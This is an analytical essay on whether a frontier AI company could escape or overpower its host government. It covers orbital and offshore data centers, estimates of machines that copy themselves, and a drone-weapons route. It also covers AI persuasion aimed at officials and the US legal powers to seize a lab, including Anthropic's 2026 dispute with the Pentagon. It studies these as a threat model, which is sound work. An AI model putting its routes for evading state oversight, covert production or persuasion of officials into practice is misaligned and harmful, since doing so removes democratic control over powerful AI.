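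The Gulf states have benefited most from the deals. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually use 5 GW, and OpenAI is a partner in its first large project. That November the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If a GB300 is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, each allowance is about 8 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

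A lab that moved its work to Abu Dhabi would still need American licenses to expand the site or replace its chips. If it fell out with Washington, the installed chips would run for years, provided the Emirates kept supplying power. But the lab would then depend on the Emirati government, which controls companies on its territory much more closely than Washington controls those in the United States. Washington could also offer the Emirates more chips in exchange for shutting the site down, and the Emirates would have good reason to agree.

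A firm might look for a host weaker than itself. Anthropic's $237 billion in cash is more than many governments collect in a year. But weak states are usually small, and small states often have too little electricity. Colossus 2 would need about half as much power as Iceland generates. Even if the host had spare electricity, the firm would depend on a small army for protection against larger ones.

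American law can also apply to the model itself. The June export control directive against Anthropic's models involved no hardware shipments. An American company and its American staff remain subject to such orders wherever the company puts its servers.

### Data centers in orbit

The day after the November election, Musk posted that "data centers in space" were "looking pretty appealing right now." IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Eyes Space Escape for AI Data Centres* notes that the post gave no timetable and that the idea was not new. In January, SpaceX had asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to run up to a million satellites as orbital data centers. In March, Musk had predicted that computing in orbit could become cheaper than on the ground within two or three years.

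Data centers in orbit are attractive because they would have constant sunlight and no neighbors to object. They are hard to engineer, however, because a satellite in a vacuum can get rid of heat only by radiating it. If the solar panels turned a quarter of the sunlight into electricity and the radiators ran at 27°C, giving off heat from both sides, one gigawatt of computing would need about three square kilometers of panels and 1.2 of radiators. The US Government Accountability Office, which advises Congress, warned in April that such large solar arrays need more development.

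For now SpaceX is expanding mostly on the ground. It aims to grow from 1.7 GW at the end of September to as much as 3 GW by the end of the year and 13 GW in 2027, according to Soni, in *Elon Musk's business empire braces for Democratic wave as Texas flips blue*.

If a company put its data center in orbit, police could not enter it. At 100 kilowatts per satellite, a gigawatt of capacity would be spread over 10,000 satellites, with no single substation to switch off. A government could order the company to shut the satellites down, but if the company refused, officials would have to seize its ground stations, jam its signals or attack the satellites.

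The company would still need the state's permission to get there. A US company needs a Federal Aviation Administration license to launch, even from another country, and an FCC license for its satellites' radio links. The company would keep needing these permissions, because satellites wear out. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites last about five years, so a fleet of 10,000 with the same life would lose about 2,000 a year if the state grounded the rockets.

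International law gives the state a reason to keep control. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments are internationally responsible for what their private companies do in space, and must authorize and continually supervise it. The country that registers a satellite keeps legal jurisdiction over it. American authorities therefore have legal jurisdiction over an American satellite running AI models, much as they do over a building in Memphis.

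SpaceX could try to move its satellite business to another country. That country would have to authorize and supervise it, and the company would need a launch site there for the world's largest rockets. Moving the rockets themselves would require American approval, because export law treats rocket technology much like weapons.

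## Davidson's calculation of how fast software could become factories

A firm would depend less on other people's land, power and chips if it could quickly build its own factories. In August 2025, Tom Davidson of Forethought tried to estimate how quickly it could do so. His essay, which he called speculative, is mostly about whether one country could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, and an appendix covers the same question for one company. He thought a company was unlikely to do this, but found the idea "surprisingly plausible."

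### Why a bigger economy might grow faster

Today a country can use its output to build more machines but not more workers. Davidson thinks this would change once AI and robots could do all human work. A country could then use its output to build more workers, which would produce still more output.

New ideas strengthen the effect. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* explains that a country that doubled its machines and workers could double its output by running two copies of everything. But it would also have twice as many researchers, and because any number of people can use an idea at once, their extra ideas would make output more than double.

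Davidson describes this kind of growth with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one economy starts at 100 and grows at 3 percent, and another starts at 50 and grows at 1.5 percent. After 30 years the first has reached 1,000 and the second 91. After 33 years they stand at 10,000 and 99, and the first produces 99 percent of their combined output. A few months later the formula gives the first economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits begin to matter.

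An economy that is 50 percent larger than its rival and growing at 3 percent a year is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead. But once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large as its rival. An AI lab's lead grows in the same way when research speeds up.

### Trade and copying

Countries that trade grow as one economy, which weakens the argument. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading, the rest of the world could form a bloc three times its size and outgrow it. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow everyone else. He thinks a country that leads in AI could reach that share, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900. If US output rose eightfold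 relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70 percent.

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson supposes that ending trade might cut every country's output to a third of its former level. A leading country with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its output doubled every year, it would return to its earlier level in about 19 months.

Davidson is much less sure how to answer the objection that others would copy the leader. Imitating a technology is easier than discovering it, and a buyer can take a robot apart. AI companies would also earn the most by selling their AI to factories everywhere, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If American AI taught German workers to build better robots, the robots would be in Germany. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to ban its own companies'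 most profitable sales. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined effort to stop others from copying it.

A company would find this easier than a country would, because one management can turn down any sale that helps a rival, but the company would start from a much smaller base.

### $1 trillion and nine months

In Davidson's scenario, one company first gets a monopoly on frontier AI. It might automate AI research before anyone else, then use its better software to attract investment and buy most of the world's AI chips. It might also lobby for rules that favor it, or sabotage its rivals. Since AI would soon do far more thinking than people, the company would control nearly all of the world's mental labor.

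That labor would need machines. Davidson assumes the company must own more than half of the world's physical capital, meaning its factories, equipment, buildings and roads, before a rival catches up. He values this capital worldwide at about $400 trillion, four times the world's yearly output. Even $1 trillion a year would not buy enough, so the company would have to buy machines that could build more machines.

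Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left before it loses its monopoly. If its capital doubled every month, it would end with $1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion, more than everyone else combined.

Davidson thinks doubling would probably be slower than that. He estimated a doubling time of about one year for the period just after AI matches human workers. At that rate, the company would have $1 trillion × 2^(9/12), or $1.7 trillion, after nine months, which is about 0.4 percent of the world's capital. Nine months is also about two months longer than OpenAI's lead on Epoch AI's index in 2025.

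He later added a note saying that his calculation started too early, because the company has to overtake the world only by the time others have AI about as good as its own, not when its AI first matches people. He expects others to catch up only after the leader's software explosion has run its course. By then the company would have much stronger AI to design its machines and would have had longer to experiment with robots, which he said made success more plausible.

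The doublings could also get shorter as the company learned. If the first took about 2.4 months and the pace rose steadily, becoming twice as fast after every three doublings, the company would still complete nine doublings in nine months.

### The same sum for the United States alone

A firm would not need to match the whole world to outgrow its host state. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) put US fixed assets at $95.7 trillion at the end of 2025. The figure for private business, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), is a year older.

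| What the firm has to match | Value | Doublings from $1 trillion | Time if capital doubles yearly | Doubling time needed to match it in nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World physical capital | $400 trillion | 8.6 | 8.6 years | 1.0 month |
| All US fixed assets | $95.7 trillion | 6.6 | 6.6 years | 1.4 months |
| US private business assets | $35.9 trillion | 5.2 | 5.2 years | 1.7 months |
| US equipment | $11.3 trillion | 3.5 | 3.5 years | 2.6 months |
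| Federal government's fixed assets | $4.9 trillion | 2.3 | 2.3 years | 3.9 months |

The United States has about a quarter of the world's capital, so a firm trying to outgrow it instead of the whole world needs only two fewer doublings. If capital doubles once a year, the firm still needs more than six years.

The equipment row is probably the fairest comparison. Most of the country's fixed assets are structures, and households and nonprofit organizations own $33.5 trillion of the total, much of it homes, which would be of little use to either side in a contest for power. The federal assets row makes the firm look stronger relative to the government than it would be, because a government can requisition factories it doesn't own.

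A real lab would also start with less than $1 trillion. Anthropic has $237 billion in cash, about two doublings short of that, and needs much of it for compute.

### Kokotajlo's reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replied to Davidson online that he thought a company's chances were better. In his scenario, the company trades with the rest of the world until its robot economy can grow without outside help. It sells software, drugs, films and consulting, and spends the income on raw materials and on workers who build its first robots and factories. It keeps its best AI and machines for itself.

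Kokotajlo also doubted that laggards could keep up by copying the leader's products. Human engineers need months or years to take a product apart and work out how to make it. If the leader's technology improved a hundred times faster than normal, their copy would be obsolete by the time they finished it. Davidson replied that the engineers would have AI too, either because the leader sold it to them or because a second lab was close behind. Kokotajlo accepted that this would speed up copying, but expected AI six months behind the leader's to be too weak to keep pace.

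They also disagreed about how much a company like ASML, the Dutch maker of advanced chip machines, could demand. Davidson thought ASML could ask for a large share of the profits, or wait a few months and deal with the second lab. Kokotajlo suggested the leader could buy ASML, hack it, or offer its suppliers and staff more money. Davidson answered that much of ASML's knowledge is in people's heads or on machines with no internet connection, and that even with the suppliers' help, matching its factories would take many months.

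After the exchange, Davidson still thought the company was unlikely to succeed, though he gave it better odds than before. He thought the most plausible scenario involved a six-month lead, about $250 billion of physical capital, and robots whose numbers doubled in a month and then faster. With steady monthly doubling, $250 billion becomes $16 trillion in six months, which is more than the value of all the equipment in the United States but far short of the world total of $400 trillion. To reach that total, the company's capital would have to double every 17 days on average. Davidson allows that the real target may be lower, since only capital that is useful in an economy run by robots matters, and many of today's buildings would not be.

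Kokotajlo's scenario depends on other people continuing to sell to the company while it makes them irrelevant. They might well do so, because each seller gains from each sale. A government has more reason to look ahead, and it can ban the sales.

### How long machines take to copy themselves

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), the physicist Damon Binder tries to calculate a doubling time from records of what industry uses, whereas *AI 2027* gives a story and Davidson gives a guess. Binder starts from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The table for aluminum, for example, includes the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Other tables record how much equipment each industry holds.

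He then replaces human workers with robots and computer chips, and assumes that the economy puts all its output into making more of itself. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. Using American production methods from 2017 and no new technology, Binder calculates that output would double about once a year. Allowing for construction time, it would still double in well under two years.

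Today's economy grows much more slowly because there is little point in building a factory that nobody can staff. Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 20 months if it reinvested only half its output.

In his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder's central estimate of the shortest possible doubling time falls to between four and eight months, partly because he assumes cheap, short-lived equipment. At six months per doubling, a firm with $1 trillion would match all US equipment in 21 months and all US fixed assets in a little over three years.

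Monthly doubling would need new technology. Electricity is the tightest limit, since an economy running on today's solar panels would need about 1.6 years to recover the resources used to make its power supply. Binder calculates that lightweight panels designed to last only a year could recover the resources used to make them quickly enough for the power system to double every few weeks. But he is less sure about robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and need more precise manufacturing.

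A robot's payback time can understate how long a firm would take to double its capital. Binder notes that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of one $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks through saved wages. To double its capital in that time, the firm would also have to double the factories that make the robots, the mines and mills that supply the factories, and the power plants that run them all. His yearly figure includes all of these.

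The figure also describes a whole economy with every industry in it. A firm that bought $1 trillion of machines would own only part of the supply chain, and would have to buy steel, motors and chips from others or build those industries too. The economy would also start with few robots. Binder expects its total output to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation alone to take about four. If a country put a tenth of its output into an automated sector every year, that sector doubled yearly, and each dollar of yearly output required three dollars of capital, the sector would take about four and a half years to match the output of the rest of the economy.

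### Robots and factories in 2026

The robots in these calculations do not exist yet. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity, because today's humanoids can do little useful work. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robotic arms, which already weld cars and assemble electronics, but production of these arms was doubling only about every eight years.

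Robot hardware is getting cheap. The Chinese company Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, according to Binder, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Binder argues that robot arms have been strong and precise enough for decades and that control was the missing part. AI is starting to provide that control, and current systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

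Some plants already run with almost nobody inside. For years, the Japanese company Fanuc has used its own robots to make robots, and it can leave parts of its factories unattended for weeks. It still buys metal and chips from suppliers that employ people, so it has automated one step of the chain in Binder's tables.

Tesla's Shanghai plant began trial production eight months after groundbreaking, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is possible in China if cost is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, though a company can convert an existing American car plant in six to ten months. If Davidson's company spent its nine-month monopoly building its first robot factory in the United States, the monopoly would probably end before the factory opened.

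The supply of parts is another limit. Humanoids need reducers, gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement, and the world makes enough of some kinds for only about 500,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière thought that if robots suddenly became capable enough to create huge demand at the end of 2027, output of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million would be plausible.

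Ten million robots working around the clock would put in as many hours as 42 million people working 40-hour weeks, more than three times the number who work in American manufacturing. A firm that owned them all would be formidable, but it would need the output of every robot manufacturer in the world, three years after the demand appeared.

The estimate leaves out robots that help build robots, and it assumes ordinary people manage the work. Both choices probably make it too low for Davidson's scenario. A firm with far better AI than anyone else's might redesign the robot to avoid scarce parts, but it would still have to wait for the first factories.

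### AI as the foreman

A firm could start sooner by putting its AI in charge of existing workers and factories. Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, describe this as the first of three phases of an industrial explosion. An AI that knew how to do every job in a plant could tell each worker what to do next and redesign the production line while it ran. In the second phase, machines reproduce without people, and in the third, machines build things atom by atom.

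Past emergencies suggest how quickly existing workers can raise output. Denain and Rivière collected the growth rates that followed surges in demand, and the table shows them as doubling times.

| Product | Growth in a year after the surge | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
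| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.7 times | 16 months |
| World production of small piloted drones, Ukraine war | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| Davidson's monthly doubling | 4,096 times | 1 month |

These are increases in one product, often at the expense of others. American car makers could build tanks because they had stopped building cars. A whole economy cannot grow that way, but a firm that wanted only robots could if it took over enough car plants. A private firm would have to outbid everyone else for those plants, whereas the governments in these cases could redirect entire industries and guarantee to buy what they made.

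The firm would not need many workers. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 to 120,000 could run factories making 10 million humanoids a year. But those workers could strike, leave or talk to the police, and a government could tax or close the factories. Human labor would let the firm start sooner, but without the secrecy and loyalty that robots are supposed to provide.

### The weapons route

Davidson asks whether an economy could come to dominate without military force. A firm willing to use weapons might need far less capital. Ukraine's drone makers began in small workshops and now produce more than two million small piloted drones a year. The simplest kind typically costs around $500, so two million would cost about $1 billion, a thousandth of the capital Davidson assumes his company has.

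Denain and Rivière found drones the easiest robots to produce quickly, because they do not need purpose-built factories. They share many parts with civilian drones, so orders for those parts would not look alarming. Binder notes more generally that the machines that build drones can also build houses. An official who inspected a highly automated factory might therefore learn little about what it would make next month.

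Armed drones also need explosives, however, which a US company can't make without a federal license, and large purchases would attract attention. Ukraine also expanded drone production with government money and protection, to fight a foreign army. A firm's drones would have to defeat its host state's armed forces, which already have large stocks of weapons and jamming equipment and could legally raid the firm's workshops.

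Kokotajlo expects quality to matter more than numbers. If AI made technology advance a hundred times faster than normal, a six-month lead would be worth 50 years of ordinary progress, which he compares to a modern army fighting one from 50 years earlier. The comparison assumes that the leader has built and tested the weapons. A firm that had only designed them would still need materials, test ranges and factories, and Davidson's nine months might end before it had built many weapons. If production doubles every year, as in Binder's scenario, a nine-month head start gives the leader only 1.7 times as much production as a rival that began equal.

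Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could get around this in under three months at more than 5 percent but less than half. It would design microscopic machines from theory, then hire thousands of laboratories to run the few experiments it needed. Nobody has built anything like these machines, so there is little evidence on how many experiments that would take.

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment objected that economic size no longer determines who can coerce whom. The US economy is about 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating it. Davidson answered that a large enough lead in technology might eventually let a country disable such weapons. Nuclear weapons would protect a host state less from a company than from a foreign power, because the company's factories would be among the state's own citizens.

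### What economists doubt

Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much, even if it can match people at most work. A common reason is that the tasks left to people would slow the whole economy, just as they would slow an automated research project. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones argued in a 2017 paper on AI and growth that these tasks make up a larger share of the economy's costs as everything else gets cheaper.

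Binder replies that people could move from automated jobs to the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed a person, output could grow 20-fold, or more than four doublings, before workers ran short. This answer works better for a country than for a firm. American private businesses have about $270,000 of capital for each worker, so a firm with $11.3 trillion would need about 42 million workers at that ratio. If machines did 19 tasks in 20, it would still need about two million, roughly as many as Walmart employs worldwide, and any of them could refuse to help the firm defy the government.

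Other economists expect smaller effects because they assume weaker AI. Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 1 percent to US GDP over a decade. Binder objects that such estimates in effect assume AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. RAND modeled the years from 2025 to 2045 and found that embracing AI agents could raise annual economic growth by about 3.8 percentage points. Added to ordinary growth of 2 percent, that would double output every 12 years. This would be extraordinary by historical standards, but too slow for a firm to overtake a state during a lead of a few months.

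Both sides often cite Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), they weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They thought explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted.

One participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* raised a more practical doubt, expecting it to take 10 to 20 years to go from the first robot that could truly replace a person to 100 million or more in use, and compared this with the slow spread of Waymo's self-driving taxis. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely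 it is.

Regulation is a bigger obstacle for a single firm than for the spread of robots worldwide. Binder thinks no ban would last everywhere, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than its neighbors, and some country would agree to host them. But a firm trying to outgrow its host state needs that state's permission or another place to move its machines. Davidson's estimate that a company could succeed depends on the government not intervening, and he notes that the government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

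## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and whether a firm could resist seizure

In 2026 the US government intervened against Anthropic twice. The Pentagon cut the company off after Anthropic refused a contract term, and a few months later officials used an export control order to suspend its newest models. These cases show which tools officials use and how a lab responds, though neither was a seizure.

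### The demand and the refusal

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

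In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on autonomous killing and surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei argued in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

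The Pentagon also had a reasonable worry that commanders would need a supplier's permission in the middle of an operation. Michael stated in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, cites press reports identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

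On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage bans. Lin noted that these threats contradict each other, because using the act would mean Anthropic was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

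Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies dropped Claude within days.

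The government was not united, however. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was starting to use Claude Mythos Preview.

### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

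In California, Lin blocked the penalties on March 26 and ruled them illegal on August 27. Section 3252, the law before her, covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. She found that the government had no evidence Anthropic would do so and had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She also found that officials had denied Anthropic a chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company.

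Anthropic lost one argument in that case that matters for later disputes. Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the president lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using its products. She also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose any AI supplier it liked.

The second case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, which ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026). The law at issue, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person" who might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the government did not have to prove hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and that this counts as manipulation even if the company's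 intentions are noble. The court accepted that the Pentagon had skipped required procedures but called the error harmless.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Her reading would have limited the law to cases such as a foreign supplier hiding malicious code. The majority's reading lets officials exclude an American company for openly limiting what its product does, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also describes this as the ruling's wider significance.

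Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision was public by early December. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction still blocks the wider ban.

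### What each side could and could not do

Anthropic could refuse to sign, criticize the government and sue, but it could not enforce its bans on certain uses of Claude. Lin found that Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude, and cannot change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. To replace an installed model, Anthropic must train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before using. The government first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during a battle, then abandoned the claim.

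Officials could stop buying from Anthropic, make their contractors stop using Claude on military work, and turn to a rival. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. But officials could not drive Anthropic's other customers away, at least under Section 3252. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company estimated that the full penalties would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

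The dispute did little visible damage to Anthropic's growth, and the company completed its record share sale in November. This is only weak evidence that a lab can withstand government pressure, because Lin's injunction had blocked the harshest penalty since March.

The Pentagon also found it hard to stop using Claude. It used Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). When CNBC asked Michael nearly nine months after Trump's order whether the Pentagon used Claude at all, he said it did not for war or supply chain work, which leaves open other uses. He also said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development, but RedState reports that Anthropic allows it and forbids only autonomous weapons.

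Anthropic refused to sign a contract, which is different from refusing an order. Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether the company would have obeyed, though its offers to help with the handover suggest that it did not want a confrontation. The case shows that a state with several suppliers can do without one of them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June the government went beyond its role as a customer. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9 and says it then received an export control directive to suspend all access to both. The Philadelphia Inquirer attributed the restriction to the White House. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives such powers to the president, and the Commerce Department normally exercises them.

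An export rule can stop sales at home as well as abroad. American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and a company with millions of customers may be unable to tell which of them are foreigners. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, with immediate effect, as it did to Nvidia in August 2022.

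Anthropic would have had a harder time fighting this order than the Pentagon's. Congress exempted export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions and was one of the main grounds on which Lin ruled for the company. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, but judges rarely second-guess export policy.

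The government kept models of this class off the market for at most twelve weeks, since Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1. Still, officials had stopped sales of what may have been the world's best model without entering a building. The order did not stop Anthropic from using the models itself, which would matter more than sales to a lab trying to outgrow its host state.

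### The law on taking over a lab

No American law was written for seizing an AI company. Officials would have to combine older powers.

| Power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, 1950 | Making a company put defense orders ahead of others | Congress let its seizure powers lapse in 1953 |
| Selective Service Act, 1948 | Taking over a plant whose owner refuses a defense order | Covers "articles or materials"; no court has applied it to AI |
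| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Freezing assets and blocking payments | Requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property |
| Classification | Restricting information to people with clearances | Applies only to information the government owns, produces or controls |
| Insurrection Act, 1807 | Using troops to enforce federal law | Meant for resistance that courts and police cannot overcome |
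| Eminent domain | Taking private property for public use | Congress must authorize it, and the government must pay |

The Defense Production Act is weaker than Hegseth's threat implied. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a defense order if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. Anthropic could have argued that its two bans were such terms. Willfully breaking the act's priority rules carries a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The fine would be negligible for a company with $237 billion, but the prison term might worry its executives.

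The leading case on seizure began on April 8, 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. Workers were about to strike during the Korean War, and Truman said the army could not go without steel. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman had no power to seize the mills, and he returned them.

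Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power to seize property has to come from Congress or the Constitution. Truman had neither source of authority, and he had not met the conditions of the two laws that then allowed seizures. Justice Robert Jackson added the test that courts now use most, under which a president's power is strongest when he acts with Congress's approval and weakest when he acts against its wishes. Truman's power was at its weakest because Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in 1947.

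A president who seized a lab without a law behind him would therefore probably lose in court. But Truman held the steel mills for 55 days before he lost. In that time, a government could copy all of an AI lab's models and records, and returning the lab would not undo that. Congress can also act fast when frightened, as it did when it authorized military force three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

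The Constitution requires the government to pay fairly for property it takes. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets count as property, so the government would presumably owe something for model weights too. Investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in November, an amount the Treasury collects in about 15 weeks. The owner usually has to sue for the money afterwards, so the duty to pay makes a seizure expensive without delaying it.

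The government might not have to pay if it only ordered a lab to stop. In 1942 federal officials closed American gold mines to free equipment and miners for the war. The mine owners sued, and in 1958 the Supreme Court denied them compensation because the government had never taken possession of the mines. An order to switch off a training run would be closer to that case than to Truman's.

### Buying in instead of taking over

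A government can also try to gain influence over a lab by owning part of it. In 2026 Trump spoke about federal stakes in AI companies, Senator Bernie Sanders made his own proposal, and OpenAI reportedly offered the government 5 percent. At OpenAI's spring valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $43 billion.

The arguments resemble those over the chipmaker Intel, in which the government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10 percent in exchange for subsidies. Sanders supported that deal because he thought taxpayers who fund a company should share its profits. Rand Paul, a Republican senator, called it a step toward socialism. Left-wing critics of such deals tend to worry that a government that profits from a company will regulate it gently.

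That worry applies especially to AI. If the Treasury owned a large share of a lab, every safety rule that slowed the lab would cost the Treasury money, so officials would have one more reason to let it grow.

Small stakes also give little control. The government promised to be a passive investor in Intel, with no seat on the board, and to vote with the board on most matters. A five percent stake in OpenAI would not give officials access to its unreleased models unless the contract granted it. At Anthropic, even a majority of the ordinary shares would not be enough to outvote the founders.

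A golden share would do more. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single share that lets the president veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad. A similar share in an AI lab could let officials veto the internal use of a new model. But the veto would only help if the company obeyed the law.

### Courts and public opinion

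If officials decided to seize a lab whose AI was far beyond anyone else's, the lab would probably start by suing. Anthropic got its first injunction in 17 days without superhuman help. Better AI could find weak points in a seizure order within minutes and draft challenges for every court that might hear them.

The government can respond by acting under several laws at once, as Hegseth did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government then only had to win once. It can also act first and litigate later. Anthropic asked the Washington court on March 11 to suspend its designation, and the judges refused in April. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United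 States Department of War*. Judges would probably give a government fighting an out-of-control AI lab even more leeway.

A lab could also try to stop officials from acting at all by persuading voters or the officials themselves. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a study by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI persuaded people better than champion debaters did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. A chatbot company can hold such conversations on a huge scale. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

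Persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading a soldier to disobey. Money has also failed to buy protection, since Elon Musk's $224 million did not save his candidates in Texas. If the public caught a company using its chatbot to campaign against the government, many users would stop trusting it. Targeting a small number of officials would be more dangerous. If three advisers tell a president that a takeover would give China the lead, he needs little more persuading, and in *AI 2027* that argument is enough.

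### Cutting off the state

A lab that supplies the government could threaten to stop. Officials clearly feel some dependence, since Trump and Hegseth both ordered Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for months, even after calling it a danger. A bank or hospital that uses a lab's model through the internet would lose access immediately if the lab switched it off.

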